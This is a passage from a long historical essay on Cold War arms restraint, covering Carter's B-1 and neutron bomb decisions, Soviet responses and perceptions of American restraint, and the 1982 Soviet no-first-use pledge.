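Carter had kept the B-1 test programme going partly so that he or a successor could change course. Ronald Reagan made the bomber a symbol of his commitment to defence in the 1980 campaign and revived it in October 1981. The Tu-160 first flew two months later, far too soon to have been a response to Reagan's decision. The United States built 100 B-1s, kept arming B-52s with cruise missiles, and developed the B-2 stealth bomber. If Soviet leaders had answered Carter in 1977 by giving up the Tu-160, they would still have faced the B-1, along with the weapons meant to replace it.

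## What did the United States get for deferring the neutron bomb?

Carter asked Moscow for nothing when he cancelled the B-1. When he put off the neutron bomb nine months later, on 7 April 1978, he said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. Within three weeks Brezhnev promised not to build neutron bombs either, but he offered nothing on the tanks and missiles that worried NATO.

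### A weapon against tanks

The neutron bomb, which officials called an enhanced radiation weapon, was a warhead for short-range missiles and artillery shells. Soviet tanks had some protection against the blast and heat of ordinary nuclear weapons, but as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017) explains, the neutron bomb's stronger radiation went through their armour and reached the crews. The weapon also left little fallout, so troops could enter the area within hours.

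NATO planned to use battlefield nuclear weapons, many of them on West German soil, if its conventional defence against the Soviet bloc's larger tank forces failed. The US Army already had one-kiloton warheads in West Germany for the Lance missile, which could fly 75 miles, and for howitzers with a range of just over 20 miles. Commanders doubted that Moscow believed NATO would use such destructive weapons among its own towns, and they thought a less destructive warhead would make the threat more credible. Critics replied that leaders would also be more willing to fire it, and that any use of nuclear weapons could lead to all-out nuclear war.

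### Protest and propaganda

The Washington Post reported on 6 June 1977 that the federal budget included money for a "neutron killer warhead". Carter (1977), in *The President's News Conference*, admitted the next month that he had not known about it. American physicists had conceived the weapon in 1958, and American officials had discussed it with the NATO allies in 1976 and heard no objection. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, later said that without the newspaper stories the United States would have deployed the weapon and nobody would have noticed.

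Western Europeans were criticising the neutron bomb within weeks. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (Van Dijk, 2015) traces the affair through American, Dutch and West German archives. In July Egon Bahr, a prominent member of West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt's party, called the weapon a symbol of "the perversion of thought". The Dutch Communist Party, which had just lost five of its seven seats in the lower house and needed a cause, led a campaign against the bomb that collected 1.2 million signatures. In March 1978 the Dutch defence minister resigned over the weapon, and the lower house passed a non-binding resolution against producing it.

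Moscow had begun its own campaign in July 1977 by warning that deployment would interfere with the strategic arms talks, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb*. The campaign came to involve the whole Soviet propaganda apparatus, according to Rothenberg (1982) in *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear Weapons Forces in Europe*, a study for the Pentagon. It used front organisations abroad, speeches by Brezhnev and his letters to world leaders. By late January 1978 NATO's ambassadors were discussing the letters. In Geneva, Soviet diplomats also submitted a draft treaty to outlaw the weapon.

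The CIA later calculated that the United States would have had to spend over $100 million to duplicate the campaign. Van Dijk could not find the basis for this figure and thought it high. One historian estimates that East Germany spent about half a million guilders (roughly $250,000) opposing the weapon, a fifth of which went to the Dutch communists. That covers only one of Moscow's allies, so it does not refute the CIA's figure, but it suggests that the Dutch campaign was cheap. Money explains only part of the protest, since both the CIA and Dutch intelligence accepted that popular opposition was genuine. In August 1977 polls, Americans favoured building the weapon by 44% to 37%, but by 1978 opposition was approaching 47%.

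### The plan that Carter stopped

Neither Carter nor Schmidt wanted to commit to the neutron bomb first. Carter wanted the Europeans to promise to deploy it before he produced it, while Schmidt wanted the United States to make the production decision alone. Schmidt also insisted that West Germany not be the only host, and that NATO first find out what the Soviet bloc would concede in return for NATO not deploying the weapon.

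By March 1978 negotiators had reached a compromise. The United States would produce the weapon, and NATO would offer to leave it out of Europe in exchange for a Soviet concession. If Moscow refused, the allies would deploy it. Governments that disliked the plan, such as the Dutch, could stay silent.

James Goodby worked on the plan at the State Department. He recalled in an oral history interview for ADST that officials never settled on what to ask for. They discussed fewer Soviet tanks or a limit on the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. Moscow had already rejected the second idea. Tass said that the SS-20 had "no relation" to the neutron bomb.

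NATO's council was due to discuss the plan on 20 March, but Carter, who was in Georgia that weekend, cancelled the meeting. Richard Burt, the New York Times reporter who broke the story of the reversal, said on *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Carter had realised he was about to commit the country to production in return for a vague European promise.

By the end of the month Carter was leaning towards cancelling the weapon. His advisers warned him against it, and Schmidt sent an urgent cable. On 4 April the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, arrived in Washington to press his government's support for production, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Carter halts neutron bomb* (1978). Three days later Carter announced a deferral instead.

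### A condition without terms

In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) said that the final decision on the neutron bomb "will be influenced by the degree to which the Soviet Union shows restraint". That restraint could be in conventional or nuclear arms programmes, or in any deployment that affected the security of the United States or Western Europe. Carter named no weapon, number or date. He did not say that he would build the neutron bomb if the Soviet Union showed no restraint, or that he would give it up if it did. He also ordered new warheads for the Lance missile and the eight-inch howitzer, and these warheads could be fitted with neutron components later.

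An administration official told reporters that the next move was up to the Russians, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin*. But it was unclear what that move should be. One press report mentioned the SS-20 and another mentioned troop cuts in Central Europe. A Soviet planner who wanted to satisfy Carter could not have known whether to offer fifty missiles or a thousand tanks, or how soon. Eisenhower's August 1958 offer to stop nuclear testing was much clearer because it included dates and conditions.

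The offer also gave Moscow little reason to make concessions. Suppose that Soviet leaders would have given up 1,000 tanks to be certain that NATO would never deploy the neutron bomb. A deal would then have been worth about 700 tanks to them if they thought deployment was 70% likely without one, but only about 200 if they thought it was 20% likely. Carter's deferral lowered their estimate, whereas the March plan would have raised it because the allies would have agreed in advance to deploy.

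Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia who led the weapon's supporters in Congress, called the deferral "an invisible bargaining chip". Six months later, The Economist also judged in *Neutron bomb wait* that the Russians were unlikely to show real restraint in return for a weapon nobody had ordered.

The March plan might not have done much better. In September 1977 Schmidt told Brzezinski that it would take two or three years to win a majority of his coalition over to deployment. Soviet leaders could have waited to see whether the allies kept their word, and encouraged the protesters in the meantime.

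### Brezhnev's promise

The first Soviet response was hostile. NZPA-Reuter reported that Tass accused Carter of trying to extract cuts in Soviet defences and to prepare Western Europeans for a later deployment. But Soviet leaders did think the deferral called for an answer. According to the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Transcript, 27 April 1978* (1978), Brezhnev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that one purpose of his recent talk with Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, had been to inform Washington in advance of Soviet "steps in response".

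Brezhnev had announced the main step two days earlier, in a speech to a congress of the Communist youth league that a German-language Soviet newspaper printed (DAZ's *Die Jugend des Landes auf dem Marsch des Kommunismus*, 1978). He called the deferral a half-measure at best, but said that in view of it the Soviet Union would not start producing neutron weapons either, as long as the United States refrained. He again proposed that both sides renounce the weapon by treaty. He also dismissed talk of a threatening Warsaw Pact superiority in Europe as harmful nonsense, which left him little room to offer cuts in tanks.

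When a reporter asked Carter about the promise the same day, he replied that it had "no significance at all", because the neutron bomb was a weapon for stopping massed tanks and the Soviet Union had no use for one (Carter 1978, *The President's News Conference*).

He was largely right. Although both sides would refrain from producing the same weapon, Brezhnev's promise gave up very little, because NATO had no tank army that threatened to overrun Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would probably have done without neutron bombs anyway.

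The promise also revealed almost nothing about Soviet aims. A government that feared NATO would have made it, and so would a government that hoped to attack with tanks, since it had even more reason to keep neutron warheads out of Germany.

Carter exaggerated a little when he said that the Soviet Union had no use for the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a CIA report from 2000 on Soviet tests in the early 1980s that simulated the effects of an American neutron bomb. Russia inherited a very small warhead with tailored radiation from that work. Brezhnev's promise might therefore have eventually restrained the Soviet Union, but by August 1981 the United States had decided to produce its own weapon, so his condition no longer held.

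Washington wanted to trade the neutron bomb for cuts in Warsaw Pact forces. Brezhnev made clear during a visit to Bonn in early May that he would not agree, according to The Press' *Brezhnev calls for cuts, but Bonn firm on N-bomb* (1978).

### Restraint wears away on both sides

By October 1978 General Alexander Haig, NATO's commander in Europe, had said several times that he saw no sign of Soviet restraint. *Slow fuze on the neutron bomb*, an article in Foreign Policy that year, had predicted that Moscow would forgo a neutron weapon of its own but would not limit the SS-20. By 1981 the Soviet Union was deploying about one SS-20 a week.

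Moscow therefore accepted the American restraint without giving anything in return, but it is harder to argue that Moscow took advantage of it. The SS-20 was already entering service when Carter made his decision, and there is no good evidence that the deferral led the Soviet Union to build the missile faster.

The United States soon moved back towards the weapon. In June a committee report described in *Neutron bomb support* urged Carter to stock components so that the army could send them quickly to Europe. In October the administration announced that it would start producing some components. The Soviet government newspaper Izvestia accused Carter of introducing the weapon piece by piece to avoid alarming the public (The Press' *Crucial time for S.A.L.T. in Moscow*, 1978). Carter could hardly blame the Soviet Union for breaking his condition, since he had set no deadline or minimum.

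Sources disagree about how far work on the neutron bomb went. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes new atomic warheads that technicians could convert into neutron weapons by inserting a "special component", which the government would not build without a separate decision. Viola, using recently declassified records, argues that the United States in effect began producing neutron warheads in 1978 but did not assemble them. In March 1980 Carter told the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss, "we are still building the neutron bomb", and mentioned containers for tritium, a form of hydrogen. This suggests that the programme went further than the magazine's account implies, although containers and other parts were not a usable neutron weapon.

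In August 1981 President Reagan ordered full production of neutron warheads for the Lance missile and the howitzer, and had them stored in the United States. He did not ask the Europeans to commit to anything, and Schmidt endorsed the decision. Moscow still gained something, because the weapon never went to West Germany, where NATO had wanted it.

### Why did Carter defer it?

Carter probably deferred the bomb more out of concern for his reputation than out of conscience, the motive many accounts give. Brzezinski recalled that Carter didn't want the world to think of him as "an ogre." One diplomat in the ADST interviews repeats a story that Carter prayed at his bedside and woke up convinced that the weapon was immoral, and Burt also thought that it offended Carter's deep feelings about the arms race. But a president who found the weapon intolerable would probably not have gone on to produce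 its parts.

Others blame the allies. Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski, recalled Genscher telling Carter that West Germany would deploy the weapon only if the Dutch did, and the Dutch would not. Two weeks before the announcement, the administration told Nunn that the allies would not go along at all, but he later concluded that they had been ready to sign. Another official in the ADST interviews heard from a White House adviser that Brzezinski had told Carter the Germans were about to back out. Carter may therefore have been reacting partly to bad information about his allies.

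Viola rejects both explanations. He argues that Carter lost faith in the weapon's military value because he feared that using it would lead to a wider nuclear war, and that he came to think the political costs outweighed the benefits. This explains Carter's reluctance to fight for the weapon but fits less well with a note that Viola quotes. In August 1978 Carter told Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accepting it, so European reluctance still seems to have mattered a great deal.

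The most plausible account combines the two. Carter thought the weapon was worth having only if others shared the blame for it, and he did not trust the allies to do so. Soviet restraint plays little part in any of the explanations, and the August note doesn't mention it. The condition in the April statement probably served mainly to make a retreat look like an offer. Carter's advisers had persuaded him to defer the weapon instead of cancelling it, so he needed to give a reason for waiting.

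### The cost within NATO

Schmidt had taken a large political risk for a weapon he had doubts about. When Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, flew to Hamburg to explain the decision, Schmidt told him he had threatened to resign to get the plan accepted in Bonn. William Woessner, who handled German affairs at the State Department, thought Europeans lost confidence in American promises and that it was a long time before any of them took such a risk for Washington again. The Paris newspaper L'Aurore ran the headline "Carter gives in to Brezhnev".

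Some governments were relieved, including the Dutch and the Norwegians, according to Burt. The official who travelled with Christopher said that Genscher himself was glad to see the weapon go. Much of the anger was about how Carter made the decision. American envoys had spent months persuading the allies to accept a plan, and he dropped it with almost no explanation. If he had refused to build the weapon in July 1977, he would have shown as much restraint towards Moscow and done much less harm to Schmidt.

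The affair also made NATO leaders more eager to show that they could agree on a nuclear weapon. In 1979 they decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, which neutron shells could not. The embarrassment of 1978 was only part of the reason. Schmidt had complained publicly about the Soviet advantage in Europe in October 1977, five months before Carter's reversal, and the SS-20 would have worried NATO even without the neutron bomb affair.

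### Did Moscow learn that campaigns pay?

According to Rothenberg, Soviet leaders believed that their campaign had caused the deferral and concluded that they could strongly influence Western decisions on weapons. They then campaigned against NATO's missile plans. Moscow certainly gave its propagandists some credit. In 1979 the Soviet ambassador to the Netherlands received an award for helping to awaken Dutch opposition to the neutron bomb.

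But the Soviet Union already knew the method. Rothenberg himself describes a Soviet campaign against American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1957 and 1958, after which Norway and Denmark refused to accept any. He also says that Moscow barely noticed NATO's May 1978 decisions to strengthen its forces, which would be odd if Soviet leaders had just discovered a winning strategy and were looking for their next target. He relied mainly on published Soviet material, which is better evidence of what those leaders claimed than of what they believed.

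The campaign probably helped cause the deferral by making the weapon harder for European governments to support. Soviet leaders could see that they had kept the weapon out of West Germany without giving up a tank or a missile, which gave them a reason to try pressure again before offering a concession. They did so against NATO's new missiles, but this time NATO went ahead with deployment. A treaty signed in 1987 later removed both those missiles and the Soviet SS-20s from Europe.

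## How did Soviet leaders read American restraint in the 1970s?

By the time Carter made his decisions on the B-1 and the neutron bomb, many Americans thought the United States had already held back a great deal over the previous decade. It had stopped adding land-based missiles by 1967, let military spending fall after the Vietnam War, and shut down its only missile defence site in 1976. The Soviet missile force kept growing, even though critics of American weapons programmes had long argued that other nuclear powers would show restraint if the United States did, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank.

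Soviet leaders might have taken American restraint for weakness, suspected a trick, or hardly noticed it. To get a better response, the United States would have had to show more resolve in the first case and more good faith in the second. In the third, it might have had no way to get one.

### What the United States had held back

The missile cap is the easiest to quantify. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) takes yearly Soviet totals from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's central offices.

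| Year | American land-based long-range missiles | Soviet ones, leaving out the oldest types |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 1,000 | 1,254 |
| 1972 | about 1,000 | 1,293 |
| 1974 | about 1,000 | 1,166 |
| 1976 | about 1,000 | 1,416 |
| 1979 | about 1,000 | 1,416 |

The oldest missiles probably account for much of the difference between these figures and the 1,600 Americans usually quoted. The gap at sea was similar. The negotiator interviewed by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers recalled that the United States stayed at 40 missile submarines while the Soviet Union went up to 62.

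The American cap on missile numbers was less generous than it looks. It was purely unilateral for only about five years, because SALT I limited missile numbers on both sides from 1972. The United States also added warheads to many of its missiles, and by the mid-1970s its thousand or so land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen the American land-based force double during the years of restraint. The Soviet Union deployed its first missile with independently aimed warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. By 1978–79 it had more than 3,000.

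Safeguard was a system of radars and interceptor missiles in North Dakota that protected missile silos. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited the missile defences either side could build, so most of the restraint in this area was negotiated. But in 1975 Congress decided to close Safeguard, the only American site, soon after it began working, while the Soviet Union kept its own site around Moscow. The United States lost little by closing it. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors at a site, and even if every one had hit its target, they would have stopped only about one in thirty of the land-based warheads the Soviet Union had by the end of the decade.

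Moscow had already got most of what it wanted from the treaty. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, points out that the treaty ended a competition in which the Soviet Union was almost ten years behind. When the United States later closed its last site, it gave Soviet leaders little more to reciprocate.

The United States could easily reverse the fall in its military spending. Freedman (1987), in *The Soviet Union and the Carter Administration*, notes that the share of American output going to defence had been dropping since Vietnam, but that the American economy was still about twice the size of the Soviet one. To match each additional percentage point of output that the United States spent on defence, the Soviet Union would have had to spend two more of its own. Carter had called for cuts of five to seven billion dollars during his campaign. In office he ended the decline and began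 a build-up, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017).

### Did Moscow see weakness?

Soviet officials often said that the world "correlation of forces" was shifting towards socialism. The phrase covered economic strength, social unity and morale as well as arms. If Soviet leaders believed this, they could have taken American restraint as another sign of American decline and a reason to push harder.

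Pipes and Zuehlke (1978), in *"Correlation of Forces" in Soviet Usage*, doubted that Soviet claims of a worldwide shift in socialism's favor were real assessments. The Soviet leadership had made the same claim in 1947, when the country was exhausted by war and only the United States had nuclear weapons. Marxism-Leninism promised that socialism would win, so officials could hardly admit to losing ground. Because they would make the claim in good years and bad, outsiders could not infer from it how they judged their position. Pipes was himself a hawk who in 1976 had led Team B, a panel of outside experts chosen for their dark view of Soviet aims. He and Zuehlke accepted that some of the claims might reflect genuine belief, and they thought that Soviet assessments of particular regions guided policy.

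Soviet writing about American *will* is more useful because it changed with events. In *The Soviet Perception of the American Will*, Papp (1979) explains that Soviet theorists judged a capitalist country's will mainly by how far its ruling class agreed. By that standard, American will was weak under President Ford. Soviet commentators saw the Watergate scandal as part of a fight over détente, the policy of easing tension between the superpowers. Moscow had begun to take Congress more seriously even before President Nixon resigned, and in March 1974 it gave Senator Edward Kennedy a welcome it usually reserved for heads of state. In early 1975, when Ford wanted more aid for South Vietnam and Congress hesitated, Soviet observers concluded that the Americans could not agree on any policy.

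Papp thought that by January 1979 Moscow had come to see Carter as a clever politician who had largely rebuilt American will. Carter had by then cancelled the B-1 bomber and put off the neutron bomb. If Soviet observers had equated restraint with weakness, their opinion of American will should have fallen under him. They had called the government weak under Ford because it could not make up its mind, but Carter showed he could make a decision when he cancelled the B-1 against its supporters' wishes.

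Papp again relied on published material. *Perceived Images* (Frei 1986), a United Nations study of how the superpowers saw each other, warns that governments have more room to be pragmatic than their official statements suggest. But Soviet writers had no obvious propaganda reason to tell their readers that American will was recovering.

American leaders worried most about what Moscow would conclude from retreats in the Third World. As they understood deterrence theory, a country that backed down in one place would look weak elsewhere. Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* tested this prediction against the lessons Soviet leaders drew from Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Iran and other crises. Hopf treated Vietnam as a crucial case and concluded that the theory failed there and in another easy test, Iran and Nicaragua. In his view, the United States did not need to fight in such places to impress Moscow,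 and doing so was counterproductive.

Freedman gives more weight to Soviet opportunism. He describes a policy of "cautious expansionism", in which Soviet leaders used force in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan because a Western military response seemed very unlikely. The two views are compatible, because Soviet leaders could see that Congress would not send troops to Angola and still expect the United States to defend West Germany. Neither view has much bearing on the missile cap, which four presidents had kept without any retreat.

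### Did Moscow see a trick?

The evidence of distrust is better. John Hines, a former U.S. Army officer and Soviet specialist, began interviewing Soviet generals, analysts and weapons designers in 1990. Both *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a study by the contractor BDM for the Pentagon, and his own thesis drew on these interviews. The thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), reports that nearly all the interviewees had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. They pointed to its accurate multiple-warhead missiles and its refusal to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons.

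They also pointed to the American missile silos, which in satellite photographs had fairly thin covers and stood close to one another and to their control centres. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), Soviet commanders reasoned that nobody would leave missiles so exposed unless they meant to fire them first. The Americans had saved money by using less concrete, and this frightened the Soviets. By the same logic, shutting a system that defended silos was unlikely to reassure Moscow.

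The clearest case of suspicion among Soviet leaders came in March 1977, when Vance took two arms proposals to Moscow. One called for deep cuts in missiles. The other kept the ceilings that Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 and postponed the disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. The Soviet leaders rejected both and made no counter-offer. The proposals were offers to negotiate rather than unilateral restraint, but the response shows how the leaders judged American motives.

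Seventeen years later, some of the people involved met at a conference in Georgia to discuss what had gone wrong, and *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) transcribes their discussion. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, denied that the deep cuts had come as a surprise. Averell Harriman, a veteran American diplomat who was in touch with Carter, had been telling the Soviets about them for months, and Vance had gone through the details with Dobrynin on 21 March. Even so, Dobrynin said, the leadership felt the proposal was "not a serious approach".

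He explained that Soviet leaders were reacting to the whole relationship. Carter seemed to be setting a new agenda, including human rights, without consulting them. Carter had written to Andrei Sakharov, the bomb designer who had objected to the 1961 tests and was now the most prominent Soviet dissident, and had received another dissident, Vladimir Bukovsky, at the White House. Brezhnev sincerely thought of such people as enemies of the regime. Dobrynin could not remember Moscow being so harsh at the start of any other administration in ten or twelve years.

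Newspapers of the time support Dobrynin's account, which he gave seventeen years later, when people often present their motives more favourably. Freedman, who worked mainly from *Pravda*, found that in early 1977 the Soviet press criticised the State Department over human rights but spared Carter until he endorsed what the department had said. On 13 March, *Pravda* rejected Carter's insistence that he could keep human rights separate from arms talks. On 22 March, days before Vance's talks, Brezhnev said that normal relations were "unthinkable" on such a basis.

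At the conference, Harold Brown thought the Soviet position had been naive. Ford had failed to turn the Vladivostok understanding into a treaty in two years, so Moscow had little reason to expect a new president to simply adopt it. Dobrynin agreed that the Soviet government should have given Vance an answer, and said Gromyko had later accepted this too. The damage did not last, and in April the Americans suggested putting the Vladivostok limits into a treaty, the hardest questions into a short-term protocol, and deeper cuts into a statement of principles for later talks. Dobrynin was soon working on this proposal with them. Soviet leaders distrusted Carter's motives, but they would still discuss terms they recognised.

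Dobrynin is less reliable on weapons, because Soviet diplomats were not told their own country's military doctrine. He joked that all they knew about nuclear war came from American sources. He could explain why the Politburo resented Carter's proposals, but he was in no position to know whether the people who planned Soviet missiles had ever thought about the American cap.

### Did Moscow hardly notice?

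Those people worked mostly for the ministries that made weapons. According to Hines's interviews, the arms industry usually got its way and the armed forces took what it produced. American analysts had assumed that Soviet generals decided what they needed and industry supplied it. Khrushchev had often cancelled weapons, but Brezhnev, who came from the defence industry, avoided decisions that would hurt any part of it. The country was at one point developing 12 long-range missiles, and factories went on making obsolete tanks alongside better ones. When Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent decades running the arms industry, became defence minister in 1976, the armed forces had been "taken over by the enemy", as one general recalled.

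When some Soviet officials suggested having fewer missiles, industry representatives objected that people would lose their jobs, a concern that an American cap on missiles did not address. Hines concluded that if the United States had cut back its programmes, the Soviet Union "probably would have forged ahead". Officials in the Carter administration had disagreed about this at the time. Optimists expected American restraint to encourage Soviet moderation, while pessimists expected the Soviet build-up to continue regardless.

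Soviet designers did respond to new American weapons. Hines found that competition with the United States drove much of the improvement in the quality of Soviet weapons, while industry's own needs drove the quantity. Designers hurried to produce multiple-warhead missiles after the Americans did. They even built a space shuttle, over the defence ministry's objections, because they wrongly believed that the American one was a military system. Designers could cite a new American weapon when asking for money, but they were unlikely to mention American restraint, which was a reason to ask for less.

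American opponents of the Safeguard missile defence system warned in 1969 and 1970 that Moscow would answer it with forces designed to overwhelm it. Gray notes that Moscow built such forces even though the ABM Treaty had reduced Safeguard almost to nothing. He concludes that Soviet planners built weapons less to offset particular American systems than to carry out lasting missions of their own, above all destroying American weapons. But the Soviet leadership chose its new missiles in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when a large American defence still looked possible. Some of those missiles may have begun as an answer to Safeguard and continued after that reason disappeared.

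The interviews should be read with some caution. Hines had no access to the relevant archives, and his witnesses were recalling events from ten to twenty-five years earlier. Soldiers had an obvious motive to blame industry for waste, although the industrialists he met told much the same story. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the BDM study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much power. Memories could also be wrong, as when Kataev insisted that the American MX missile dated from the mid-1960s, although the programme began in the 1970s.

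Kataev's papers are better evidence than his memory, and they support the interviews on the main point. Podvig used the papers to show that the Soviet leadership approved three new multiple-warhead missiles at once largely to satisfy the rival design bureaus. The cost of rebuilding silos seems to have been the main limit on how many missiles the Soviets deployed.

Interviews and documents differ on what Soviet leaders wanted. Vitalii Tsygichko, a former General Staff analyst, told Hines that once the Soviet Union had caught up in the early 1970s, its leaders set out to get ahead. General Andrian Danilevich agreed, and added that the Americans were doing the same. Hines attributes this to Soviet strategists' belief that an even balance was unstable, because a technical advance could upset it at any time, and that they would be safe only with a lead. The documents show a more limited plan to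 reach 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s and stay there. Podvig concludes that inertia drove the programme more than any effort to go beyond rough equality.

The documents are better evidence of what the Soviet Union meant to build than of what its leaders hoped to gain. The planned warhead total was almost three times the number of American land-based warheads in the mid-1970s. The United States still had more long-range warheads overall, because it kept so many on submarines and bombers. Whether the Soviet plan amounted to equality therefore depended on which weapons were counted. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) makes a similar point about Europe, where conflicting definitions of nuclear equality helped keep the arms race going.

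Indifference to American restraint is the best-supported explanation for Soviet missile numbers, since both the interviews and the documents indicate that pressures inside the Soviet Union mattered most. Distrust does more to explain the diplomacy. But if Hines's interviewees were right that the Soviets wanted a lead, the Politburo might have declined to match the American cap even if it had paid close attention to it.

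### "When we cut, they built"

Harold Brown's saying comes in two versions. In the one the negotiator remembered, the Soviets built when America built and built "even more" when it cut. The version quoted more often omits "even more", so it describes a rival that took the benefit of American restraint without reciprocating, rather than one that exploited it by building faster.

The first half of the saying fits the multiple-warhead missiles, which the Soviet Union built after the United States did. The second half is harder to test because the United States never cut its land-based missiles. It did cut its military budget, and the record on that turned out to differ from what Brown believed.

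In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet spending on new weapons had been almost flat since 1976. The agency estimated that total military spending had been growing by about 2% a year, down from 4 or 5%. A NATO study reached a similar conclusion the next year. Ramsay's *The Soviet 'threat'* quotes a report in the *Observer* that Soviet arms spending had grown for seven years at less than half the rate previously thought. Over seven years, growth of 5% a year raises spending by 41%, while growth of 2% raises it by only 15%.

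The *Observer* reported in a headline that Russia was putting the brake on military spending. Ramsay objected that only NATO's estimate had changed. He was right that Moscow had not suddenly changed course in 1984, but the CIA had found a real slowdown that began in 1976. Flat spending still bought a great many weapons. The Soviet Union was replacing hundreds of missiles in the late 1970s, so Brown could truthfully say that it was still building, though the evidence does not show that it was building "even more".

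On Gray's account, the slowdown could have been a delayed response to American restraint. He thought that Soviet planners paid more attention to the overall American defence effort than to any one weapon, and that their programmes followed the country's five-year plans. A new plan began in 1976, after several years of falling American budgets, so the timing fits.

American spending began to rise again under Carter and rose faster under Reagan, while Soviet weapons spending stayed almost flat. If Moscow had been following American budgets down, it should have followed them up. The Soviet economy is a more likely cause of the slowdown in Soviet spending. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, discusses the argument that the economy's performance suddenly worsened in the mid-1970s and that Soviet leaders took some time to realise how serious the problem was.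 In that case, factories may have started to fall behind before anyone in the Kremlin decided to spend less. A slowdown that would have happened anyway does not count as matching American restraint.

### What Washington missed

Washington did not notice the slowdown, and so did not welcome it. The main American intelligence estimate for 1977 found no reduction in the "trend and vigor" of Soviet missile programmes and projected further growth. In 1974 the highest official projection had been 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. In 1981–82 analysts still predicted about 10,000 by 1988, although the Soviets had planned roughly ten years earlier to stop at about 6,500.

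Podvig's documents show other limits that were hard to see from outside. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union worked on a warhead that could steer itself to its target and considered deploying it, but left it off that generation of missiles. From 1980 to 1984 about a hundred of its older silo-based missiles carried no warheads, which satellites could not have detected.

The most serious American error was about missile accuracy. American intelligence thought the newest Soviet missiles would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, while Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400. Blast radius grows with the cube root of a warhead's power, so a missile that misses by 375 metres needs a warhead about 3.4 times as powerful as one that misses by 250 to do the same damage to a silo. The American estimates convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy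 most of their land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991, ten years after American intelligence said it had.

Technical trouble and cost explain much of this Soviet record, and few of the limits were chosen for the sake of better relations. It would still have been useful for Americans to know about them, because fear of a Soviet surprise attack helped to justify the MX, a new submarine missile and eventually Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. Soviet denials that they wanted a first-strike capability made almost no difference to the American debate.

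Soviet secrecy was partly to blame. A government that planned to stop at 6,500 warheads could have said so and invited the Americans to hold it to that number. Dobrynin recalled that the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear weapons during the arms talks. It waited for the Americans to read out their figures for Soviet weapons, then said yes or no.

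## Why did the West dismiss the Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982?

Soviet leaders kept most of their nuclear plans secret, but on 15 June 1982 they publicly pledged not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read out the pledge, in a message from Brezhnev, at a United Nations special session on disarmament. It took effect as soon as Gromyko announced it (Brezhnev, *Message from L.I. Brezhnev, General Secretary of the Central Committee*, 1982).

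Brezhnev did not make the pledge conditional on the other nuclear powers doing the same, but he said the world's peoples had a right to expect "reciprocal steps" from them. He added that Soviet policy would continue to take their behaviour into account, which left him room to change his mind. He argued that if they all made the same promise, the result would amount to a ban on using nuclear weapons.

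Khrushchev had already promised no first use in a little-known *Pravda* article in 1963, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, repeated the promise in 1979, according to FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (1986). The 1982 pledge was the first Moscow had made in an international forum, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley*.

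### An argument already under way

In 1982, the new American missiles that NATO had agreed in December 1979 to deploy in Western Europe had not yet arrived. The Congressional Research Service (1983) put the planned total at 572, with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. NATO meant to start deploying them in late 1983 unless talks in Geneva produced an agreement first. A growing protest movement in Western Europe wanted to stop the deployment.

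Americans were also arguing about nuclear policy, and in April 1982 four former officials asked NATO, in an article in *Foreign Affairs*, to consider a no-first-use policy of its own. McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara had been national security adviser and secretary of defense in the 1960s, George Kennan had been ambassador in Moscow, and Gerard Smith had led the American delegation at the first SALT talks. They sent President Reagan an advance copy, which is in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021).

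The four argued that nobody had given a persuasive reason to believe that a nuclear war, once begun on any scale, would stay limited, and that the only clear line was between using nuclear weapons and not using them. They expected the main benefits of a new policy to come within NATO, because the allies would quarrel less and need fewer new nuclear weapons. They claimed smaller benefits from its effect on Moscow, and conceded that no declaration could guarantee that neither side would use nuclear weapons in a large war.

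The Reagan administration rejected the idea before Brezhnev made the pledge. Reagan told a news conference in May that such a declaration would serve no "useful purpose", according to The Michigan Daily's *Brezhnev says Soviets will not use nukes* (1982), published the day after Gromyko's speech.

### Why NATO planned to go first if it had to

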